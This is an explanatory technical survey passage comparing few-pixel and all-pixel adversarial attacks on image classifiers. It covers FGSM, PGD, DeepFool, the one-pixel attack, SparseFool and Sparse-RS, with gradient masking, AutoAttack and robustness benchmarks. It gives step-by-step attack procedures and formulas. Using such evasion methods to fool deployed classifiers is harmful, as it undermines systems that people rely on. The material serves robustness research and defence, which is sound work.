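# Few-pixel and all-pixel attacks on image classifiers, and whether one mechanism explains both

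## The two kinds of change and what a common explanation must predict

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". The best classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can make such a network mislabel a picture by altering it in a way that would not mislead a person, producing an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts this as an evasion attack, which changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself.

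An attacker can alter an image in two very different ways. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. The attacker can set one pixel to any colour, which is called a sparse perturbation and is easy to spot for anyone who looks closely. The other option is a dense perturbation, which shifts every one of the 3,072 values up or down by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of ordinary image files and is close to invisible.

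Few-pixel and all-pixel attacks can both make a classifier mislabel images. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed the labels of 35.20% of correctly classified test images by altering one pixel in each, on a design called Network in Network. For the same design, they list a figure of 93.67% for a method that alters all 1,024 pixels. They describe their attack as "the opposite" of the usual kind because it limits the number of pixels changed but not the strength of the change, while most attacks limit the strength but not the number of pixels.

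### From pixels to a decision

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, usually rescaled so that 0 means dark and 1 means full brightness. On this scale, one step of the file format is 1/255, and eight steps are 8/255, or about 0.031. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. Most layers in a convolutional network compute each output by multiplying the values in a small patch of the layer below by learned weights and adding the products, using the same weights at every position. This operation is called convolution. The part of the image that can influence a unit is that unit's receptive field. Receptive fields widen with depth because each layer combines patches of the layer below, so one altered pixel can influence a large part of the deeper layers. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, stress that convolution is linear, so a change to one input alters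 every sum that includes it. Convolutions are separated by simple non-linear functions. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the highest one decides the label. To follow an attack it is enough to watch a single number, the margin:

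$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z_y$ is the logit of the true class and the other term is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The network classifies the image correctly when the margin is positive and misclassifies it when the margin is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. An attack on a correctly classified image is an attempt to move it across that boundary with a small change, and sparse and dense attacks use different measures of the change's size.

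The gradient of the margin is a list of 3,072 rates, one per value, each giving how fast the margin changes as that value rises a little. It supplies a cheap forecast for any change $\delta$:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the rate for value $i$. This is the first-order approximation. It ignores curvature, meaning that the rates themselves change along the way.

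### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers measure the size of a change in four ways. L0 counts the entries that changed, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares), and L-infinity is the largest single change. For colour images, L0 normally counts pixels rather than individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, and most later work does the same.

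In a toy picture of four grey pixels, raising one pixel by 0.8 has the same L1 size as raising all four by 0.2. But the single-pixel change is four times as large by L-infinity, twice as large by L2, and a quarter of the size by L0. The table also includes the two changes to the CIFAR-10 picture, where the single pixel goes from black to white.

| Measure | One of four grey pixels, by 0.8 | All four grey pixels, by 0.2 | One colour pixel, black to white | All 3,072 values, by 8/255 |
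|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1,024 |
| L1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 96.4 |
| L2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| L-infinity | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.031 |

The recoloured pixel is a change about 32 times as large as the all-pixel change in L-infinity, about 1/32 as large in L1, and practically equal in Euclidean length. The near-equality is a coincidence of the numbers 8, 255 and 3,072, but it is useful because it rules out any simple claim that one kind of attack changes the picture less.

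The near-equality also helps to explain why gradients are more useful for dense attacks than for sparse ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound for a single pixel: the first-order prediction can miss the true change in the margin by up to $\lambda C/2$, where $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient for that pixel can change. For a tiny step, the error would shrink with the square of the step, but a full pixel change is large enough that high local curvature can make the error large. The dense shift is about as long, so its error could be of the same order if the curvature is similar. But its predicted effect sums contributions from 3,072 gradient entries instead of three, and an attacker can take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

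A budget is the largest change an attack may make, which is $k$ pixels for a sparse attack and $\epsilon$ per value for a dense one. The usual dense budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under attack. At the 8/255 budget, the networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) trained to resist attack had 27% to 64% robust accuracy, compared with 82% to 94% accuracy on unmodified images.

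The two budgets also differ in shape. Zhong and Liu (2024) point out in *Sparse-PGD* that the set of allowed dense changes is convex, while the set of allowed sparse changes is not. Averaging two allowed dense changes gives another allowed change, but averaging two one-pixel changes at different positions gives a change to two pixels, which breaks a one-pixel budget. A search that moves smoothly between candidates therefore stays within the dense budget but repeatedly breaks the sparse one.

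L1 lies between the two, since an attacker can spend the same total on a few values or on many. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, held the L1 total fixed (at 4 for CIFAR-10, slightly more than it takes to turn one pixel from black to white) and capped the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, attacks kept a median 97% of their original success under caps of 32/255 or tighter. L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes, but on these networks they mostly did not need to. Results were more mixed on adversarially trained networks.

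### Access and training

NIST separates attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Either kind of attack can be sparse or dense, but the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues is black-box and the best-known dense attacks are white-box. Comparing them can therefore make an effect of the attacker's access look like an effect of the number of pixels changed.

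Carlini and Wagner explain that an attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, because a better attack might succeed where the first one failed.

The standard defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the network during training and adds the resulting images, with their correct labels, to what it learns from. Zhong and Liu write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

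$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x_i+\delta_i)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is on image $x_i$. The inner maximum is the attacker's search within the budget, and the outer minimum is the developer's choice of weights. The developer must choose the budget before training, and the formula does not guarantee protection against changes outside it.

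### Two meanings of "one mechanism"

Kotyan and Vargas (2021) note in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* that some attacks alter every pixel slightly and others alter a few pixels strongly, yet "very little information is available" on why such different adversarial images exist. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known early account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that many tiny changes to an input with thousands of values can add up to one large change in the output. Su and colleagues objected that such accumulation "might not be necessary" as an explanation, since their attack changed only one pixel. Their attack shows that not every adversarial example needs accumulation across many pixels, but it leaves open whether a broader account covers both cases.

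"One mechanism" could mean a shared general property, most obviously high sensitivity. If the margin changes steeply with the input, thousands of small changes or one large one might each push it below zero. But any network whose margin drops below zero after a modest change is sensitive to that change, so calling it sensitive adds little unless the sensitivity comes with a number that predicts something new. A shared property also doesn't establish a shared cause. The statistical detectors in *USAD* (2026), which its main experiments tested on dense attacks, also detected sparse ones almost perfectly, although the paper describes the distortions from sparse attacks as "qualitatively different". Both kinds of attack evidently leave statistical traces, but different mechanisms could produce those traces.

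The phrase could also mean a shared specific cause, in which both perturbations produce the wrong answer through the same features or the same internal pathway. A feature is a pattern in the input, or a direction in the network's internal activity, that the network uses as evidence for a class. If the coloured dot and the faint shift both fake the same evidence for "frog", then removing the network's reliance on that evidence should weaken both attacks. This is a much riskier claim, and a more informative one if true. Kotyan and Vargas found that the two attacks disturb maps of the network's most influential pixels in different ways. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the claim but doesn't refute it, because different routes through the early layers could still meet at one feature deeper in.

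### Four tests for a common explanation

An explanation that covers both attacks should predict results that two unrelated explanations would leave to chance. An earlier experiment provides results for it to predict. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) ran a sparse and a dense attack against seven network designs on CIFAR-10. Both attacks were black-box and used evolutionary search, which largely removes model access as a confound. The sparse attack could change up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels, while the dense attack could change every value in the image by up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 brightness steps.

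To pass the *coexistence test*, an explanation must account for why one network has both weaknesses. All seven designs did, even at the smallest budgets, so Vargas and Su probably overstated the separation when they wrote that networks open to the usual attacks may not be open to one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. But which attack succeeds more often depends on the architecture. At a budget of 10, the sparse and dense attacks succeeded on 90% and 83% of images for ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, and on 63% and 97% for CapsNet, which groups its units into "capsules" and routes signals between them. A good explanation must also account for why architecture changes the balance between the two weaknesses.

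Under the *budget test*, an explanation must give an exchange rate, meaning how many freely changed pixels do as much damage as a shift of $\epsilon$ in every pixel. Euclidean length, a natural guess, does not give this rate. On ResNet, one-pixel changes with a mean length of about 192 (on the 0 to 255 scale) fooled the network on 29% of images, while one-step dense changes with a mean length of 39 fooled it on 43%. On CapsNet, the one-pixel changes (mean length 178) fooled the network more often than the dense ones (mean length 39), on 29% of images compared with 13%. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) handle a similar problem, for measures from L1 to L2, in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They tune each budget until the network's accuracy falls to a third of its normal level. This makes the comparison fair, but it only measures the exchange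 rate, which an explanation should derive from properties of the network.

Two attacks can have similar overall success rates but succeed on different images, so the *image test* compares the images on which each attack succeeds. On the 100 images of their main comparison, Kotyan and Vargas found success rates on ResNet of 85% for ten pixels and 83% for ten steps, yet around 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of the two attacks. That share would be about 2% if a single quantity, such as distance from the decision boundary, ranked all images for both attacks, and about 27% if the attacks succeeded independently of each other. The observed figure lies in between, which suggests that what makes an image vulnerable is only partly shared between the attacks. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and because a random search sometimes misses an adversarial example that exists,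 which can inflate the disagreement.

The *defence test*, the most practical one, measures how protection against one kind of change affects vulnerability to the other. In the same experiment, adversarial training on dense perturbations cut the success of the five-step dense attack on ResNet from 76% to 25%. The success of the five-pixel attack went from 73% to 66%, and that of the ten-pixel attack from 85% to 86%, changes too small to mean much with 100 images. Taken alone, this suggests that the attacks don't share a specific cause, but training against dense changes may suppress a faulty feature only over the small range of values covered in training, and leave it there for a large pixel change to exploit. Conversely, a defence that stops both attacks may have repaired two separate faults, so its success is convincing evidence of a shared cause only when the experimenter can say what the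 defence changed inside the network.

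## How small changes to every pixel are found

The first search for adversarial examples, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had no fixed budget. They looked for the shortest change $r$, in Euclidean length, that makes a network give image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$ while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a substitute:

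$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l)$$

The loss is small when the network is confident in the wrong label, and $c$ sets how heavily a larger change is penalised. They ran a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS and searched for a value of $c$ at which the label flipped. The method found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

Random changes do far less damage than changes found by the optimiser. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. The optimiser's changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced accuracy to 0%. So the direction of a change matters much more than its size, and a random direction is rarely damaging.

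### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the training loss, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. One backward pass computes the whole gradient. The sign function turns each entry into +1 or −1, so every value in the image moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With two classes, raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin, so the attack moves each value against the sign of the margin's gradient.

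The attack can ignore the size of the gradient and use only its sign because an L-infinity limit lets each value change by up to $\epsilon$, regardless of how much the others change. In the first-order approximation, value $i$ contributes $g_i\delta_i$ to the change in the margin, so the most damaging choice is to move it by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of $g_i$, however small $g_i$ is. The size of $g_i$ determines how much that move lowers the margin, and the total predicted drop is $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$.

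Take an input with five values, a current margin of 0.30 and a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| Value | Before | Gradient of the margin | Change | After | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.35 | −1.5 | +0.1 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.50 | −0.06 |

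The effects add up to −0.35, which lowers the margin from 0.30 to −0.05, so the classifier makes an error. If the attacker had instead changed each value in proportion to its gradient, with the largest change still at 0.1, the margin would have dropped by only about 0.24 and the label would not have changed. Proportional changes are best under a limit on Euclidean length, where a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

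In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Their budget of 0.25 per value, about 64 brightness steps, made the changes plainly visible. On CIFAR-10 a similar network misclassified 87.15% of images. The researchers took the success of such a crude step as evidence that many small effects add up. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 brightness steps. The narrow range of error rates suggests that a single long step uses a large budget inefficiently, because the gradient at the starting point is unreliable far from that point.

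### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

In practice the attack runs as follows:

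1. Start from a random image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set (the operation $\Pi$): pull any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
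5. Repeat from the second step.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each value change by up to 8 brightness steps and moved it 2 steps at a time, so it could go from its original level to the limit in four moves. They used 7 moves to make training images and 20 for their hardest test. The extra moves made the attack more effective even against a network they had trained to resist attack. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unmodified images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 moves of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

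The projection is trivial under an L-infinity limit because the allowed set is a box, with a separate interval for each value. The set is therefore convex, and clipping one value doesn't affect the limits on the rest. The attacker also doesn't have to decide which pixels to alter, which is the main difficulty in a few-pixel attack.

Short steps keep the gradient trustworthy. Over a path of length $s$, a forecast from the starting gradient can miss the true change by up to $\lambda s^2/2$, where $\lambda$ is again the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, now along the path. If the attacker divides the path into $T$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient at each, the errors add up to at most

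$$T \cdot \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{s}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda s^2}{2T}$$

Twenty steps therefore cut the worst-case error to a twentieth.

The allowed set is convex, but the whole problem is not, because the loss inside the box has many separate peaks. An attack that climbs from one starting point could end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but very similar in height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The similarity in height is an experimental finding about the networks they tested, and it is the main reason such a simple search works so well.

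### Stepping to the nearest boundary

PGD looks for the most damaging image within a budget. DeepFool, by contrast, estimates how small a change is enough to cause an error. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the case of a linear classifier, where the decision boundary is flat and the shortest route to it has an exact formula:

$$r = -\frac{m(x)}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}\,g$$

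A real network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates it as flat, moves the image to where that flat boundary would be, computes new gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and moves the image toward the nearest one. These steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool finally increases the total change by 2% to push the image across.

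The L-infinity version moves every value by the same amount, $m(x)/\sum_i|g_i|$, against the sign of its gradient. For the five-value input above, that amount is 0.30/3.5, or about 0.086, slightly less than the 0.1 used there.

On a CIFAR-10 network of the Network in Network design, DeepFool needed changes with an average length of 2.3% of the image's length. The 2013 optimiser needed 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds but needed 12%. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's average was 0.19%, compared with 4.7% for the sign method. The comparison favours DeepFool because it measures Euclidean length, which DeepFool minimised and the sign method did not. The sign method also had to use a single $\epsilon$ for all images. DeepFool's distances are upper bounds on the true ones, because it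 moves at each step towards the boundary that appears nearest and can miss a shorter route.

### When the gradient misleads

All of these attacks need a useful gradient, but a network can lack one and still be vulnerable. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets set in each defence's own paper.

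Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to three causes and found a way around each. Some defences include an operation with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image before classification. The attacker can run the filter as normal but compute the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged, which is accurate enough if the filter changes the image only slightly. Other defences randomise the image or the network, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages over many random draws. A third group runs the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. For those, Athalye and colleagues rewrote the attack in terms of other variables with well-behaved gradients.

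Rounding can also cause gradient masking. If a network's probability for the true class rounds to 1, the computed gradient of the standard loss is zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the pixels. A developer could produce this effect by multiplying all the logits by a large number, without changing any of the predicted labels.

To make such failures easier to catch, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, now the usual yardstick for dense attacks. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

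- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, continuing from the best image found so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, in essence the negative margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
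- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, using flat approximations of the boundary much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it to alter square patches at random positions and judge the result from the network's output scores alone.

Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four on an honest network, because it has less information to work with. If it beats the gradient attacks, something is wrong with the gradients. Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 defences, given here as robust accuracy at a budget of about 8/255, include a healthy case and two kinds of failure:

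| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

In the second row, overconfident outputs had made the gradient of the standard loss vanish, and dividing the logits by a constant restored much of the attack's strength. In the third row, FAB found no adversarial examples, while random search did better than any gradient attack. Masking had misled other developers too. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks.

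Agreement among the four attacks suggests that gradients are not masked, but does not prove it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing that the two APGD attacks had missed on its networks, and describes this as consistent with unmasked gradients. Athalye and colleagues had listed other warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or a success rate that stays below 100% with an unlimited budget. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cautions that a defence can show none of the listed signs and still appear robust because of masking.

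Gradient masking makes it even riskier to compare a white-box dense attack with a black-box sparse one, because a network with masked gradients may resist PGD but be fooled by a gradient-free few-pixel attack. An experimenter also needs to run a gradient-free dense attack.

### How well the best networks resist

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and whose newest entries date from 2024, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unmodified images and 0.0% under attack at a budget of 8/255. The top-ranked network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), scores 93.68% on unmodified images and 73.71% under attack. Its developers used adversarial training with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Dense attacks still succeed on about 21% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

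Progress has been large but uneven. The network of Mądry and colleagues stands at 44.04% on the same list, and the 98 defended networks in *VanillaBench* average 53.44%. (A caption in that paper gives 64% as the top of the range, but its text and the leaderboard both include higher scores.)

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. A modified version of the top-ranked network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack tailored to the modification lowered its score to 73.10%. For k-Winners-Take-All, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers restarted Square Attack 30 times. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated.

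On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255, but the task is harder. The 30 defended networks in *VanillaBench* average 73.12% accuracy without attack and 46.69% under AutoAttack. The best score under AutoAttack is at least 59.64%, which one network reached in June 2024. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reported AutoAttack results for further RobustBench networks on a sample of 1,000 images. Several scored between 49% and 54%.

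## How large changes to a few pixels are found

An attacker who may change only $k$ pixels must choose the pixels and their colours together, because the right colour for a pixel depends on the other changed pixels, and a pixel may be worth changing only if it gets the right colour.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so an attacker who changes one pixel and considers only the eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each at zero or full strength) has a manageable 8,192 changes to try. For 20 pixels, there are about $5.5\times10^{41}$ sets of positions and about $10^{18}$ ways to colour each set. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) point out in *SparseFool* that finding the smallest number of pixels that fools a network is an NP-hard problem, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always solves it.

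The standard dense attack, PGD, doesn't adapt well to this problem. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, built a sparse version called PGD₀. It takes a gradient step on all pixels, keeps the $k$ pixels that have changed most within the brightness limits, and restores the rest. A pixel outside the chosen set therefore begins every step unchanged, and it joins the set only if that one step changes it more than one of the chosen pixels has changed in total. Zhong and Liu describe the method as very likely to get trapped at a local maximum of the loss. The gradient also predicts the effect of a full pixel change less accurately than the effect of a dense attack's short steps.

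### Taking the gradient at face value

One of the earliest sparse attacks, the saliency-map attack published by Papernot and colleagues in 2016, still relies on the gradient. It computes how the output for each class responds to each pixel, then scores pixels by how far a change of fixed size would push the image towards a chosen wrong class. It alters the pixels with the highest scores, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the label changes. It never restores an altered pixel, so a poor early choice permanently counts towards the limit on altered pixels.

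The attack is also slow because it searches over pairs of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has about 524,000 pairs, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet image has about 1.26 billion. Modas and colleagues left the attack out of their ImageNet tests for this reason.

On a Network in Network classifier for CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found that the saliency-map attack always succeeded but changed a median of 47 pixels. Their own search, which used no gradients, needed a median of 2, so most of the saliency-map attack's changes were unnecessary.

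### Evolving a single pixel

Su and colleagues did without gradients. Their one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, an optimisation method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of a pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel attack uses 15 numbers. The search has five steps:

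1. Create 400 candidates, with positions spread evenly over the image and colours drawn from a bell curve centred on the middle of the brightness range.
2. Make 400 children, each from three randomly chosen candidates: $x_{\text{child}} = x_{r1} + 0.5\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$.
3. Apply each child's change to the original image and read the network's class probabilities.
4. Compare each child with the one parent that has the same place in the list, and keep the better of the two.
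5. Repeat for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the network's probabilities have shifted far enough.

(The paper prints a plus sign inside the bracket, but it calls the formula "usual", and the usual formula subtracts.)

Suppose the three candidates are at (20, 8), (14, 10) and (10, 4), with red values of 150, 250 and 50. The child is at (20 + 0.5 × 4, 8 + 0.5 × 6), or (22, 11), and its red value is 150 + 0.5 × 200, or 250. While the candidates are scattered, the differences between them are large, so children are far from their parents. As the candidates cluster around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Comparing each child with only one parent keeps the population varied, which lowers the risk that all candidates converge on the same mediocre pixel.

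"Better" means a higher probability for a chosen wrong class in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, and a lower probability for the true class on ImageNet. The attack needs only these probabilities, so it also works on networks that have no usable gradient. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, producing an adversarial image took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 network evaluations.

### Why reported one-pixel success rates differ

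The most often quoted success rate for this attack is 68.36%, but Su and colleagues also reported rates as low as 16.04%. Using the same search settings, Vargas and Su succeeded in 318 of 1,000 attempts on a ResNet. In another run on 5,000 images, they succeeded 1,638 times on ResNet and 2,934 times on LeNet, a small early convolutional network. The table gives the rates for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 | Original CIFAR-10 |
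|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |
| ResNet | – | 33% |
| LeNet | – | 59% |

The headline figure is the average of the three Kaggle rates. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, distributes a test set of 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or speckled with bad pixels. Su and colleagues also included images from this set that the networks already misclassified, but on the original test set they attacked only correctly classified images.

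Counting existing mistakes as successes cannot account for the whole gap. Network in Network was right on 87.70% of the Kaggle images. If all its mistakes counted as successes and the attack worked on 35.20% of the rest, the success rate would be about 43%, well below 72.85%. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the original images made attacks harder. The researchers also made small changes to two of the networks between the experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

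The choice of optimiser matters too, and more for some networks than others. On the Kaggle images, a random search over pixels and colours succeeded on 49.70% of images for the All Convolutional Network but only 15.57% for VGG16, where differential evolution reached 63.53%. The fairness of this comparison is unclear because the paper describes the random search both as making 100 tries per image and as using the same 80,000 evaluations as differential evolution. Even so, damaging pixels were evidently much more common for the All Convolutional Network than for VGG16.

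The 16.04% comes from AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on 150 images of 227 by 227 pixels. These images have about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so one pixel is a much smaller share of the image and the search has many more pixels to choose from. Su and colleagues kept the same search settings, so the low rate may reflect a weak search as much as a robust network. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* instead reports 70.97% of images across three networks, which probably comes from an earlier version of Su and colleagues' paper.

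For a single pixel, an attacker can replace the evolutionary search with a nearly exhaustive one. CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's gradient-free attack, first tries all eight extreme colours at every position. If none of the 8,192 resulting images fools the network, it ranks the changes by how much each moved the network's outputs and combines several of them at random. It draws only from the 100 best, and is 199 times as likely to pick the best as the hundredth. The attack needed a median of 2 pixels on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, so one pixel was enough for at most about half of them. That is more consistent with the rates of 23% to 35% on original images than with the headline figure. Where one pixel failed, a second was often enough.

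### Moving to a flat boundary, one value at a time

SparseFool, the attack by Modas and colleagues, uses gradients and, like DeepFool, treats the decision boundary as flat. The smallest change in L1 size that reaches a flat boundary alters just one value, the one with the steepest gradient. An L1 version of DeepFool therefore finds very sparse changes, but it ignores the limits on brightness. This version fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet network, on almost all images by changing 0.037% of the pixels, about 19 of 50,176. Many of the new values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255, and clipping them to that range reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping has little effect on dense attacks, because few of their small changes cross the limits and no single pixel matters much.

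SparseFool enforces the limits on pixel values during the search. It runs ordinary DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, and uses the gradients there to define a flat approximation of the boundary. It then changes the value with the steepest gradient until the image reaches the flat approximation or the value reaches its limit. If the value reaches its limit first, the attack fixes it there and moves on to the value with the next steepest gradient. If the image reaches the flat approximation but the network's label hasn't changed, the attack computes a new approximation from the current image and repeats.

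The five-value input from the account of the fast gradient sign method shows how a sparse attack differs from a dense one. The margin was 0.30, and the value at 0.35 had the steepest gradient, −1.5. Raising that value by 0.20 brings the predicted margin to zero without changing the other four. If the margin were 1.20, raising the same value by 0.65, to its limit of 1, would lower the predicted margin by 0.975. The attack would then remove the remaining 0.225 by lowering the value with the next steepest gradient, 0.9, from 0.50 to 0.25.

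SparseFool is fast but changes more pixels than necessary. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 it changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels (13 of 1,024) and took 0.69 seconds per image. The saliency-map attack changed about 40 pixels in 8.7 seconds. A version of the one-pixel attack that adds pixels until it succeeds needed only about 2, but it took 167 seconds per image, so Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. On MNIST digits, SparseFool needed fewer pixels than this extended one-pixel attack, about 13 compared with about 74. The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search, which has to tune hundreds of numbers with a population of 400 when it changes 74 pixels. That may be why it did so badly.

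### Random swaps that keep only improvements

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) obtained much better results with a simple random search. The attack starts with $k$ random pixels, each set to a random extreme colour. At every step it restores some of these pixels to their original colours, changes the same number of new ones, and runs the network on the result. It keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen. It swaps many pixels at a time at first and fewer as the run goes on, much as a dense attack shortens its steps.

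The search moves directly between allowed sets of pixels, so the non-convex budget is not an obstacle. The attack also uses the entire budget from the start, setting exactly $k$ pixels to extreme values instead of trying to find the smallest change.

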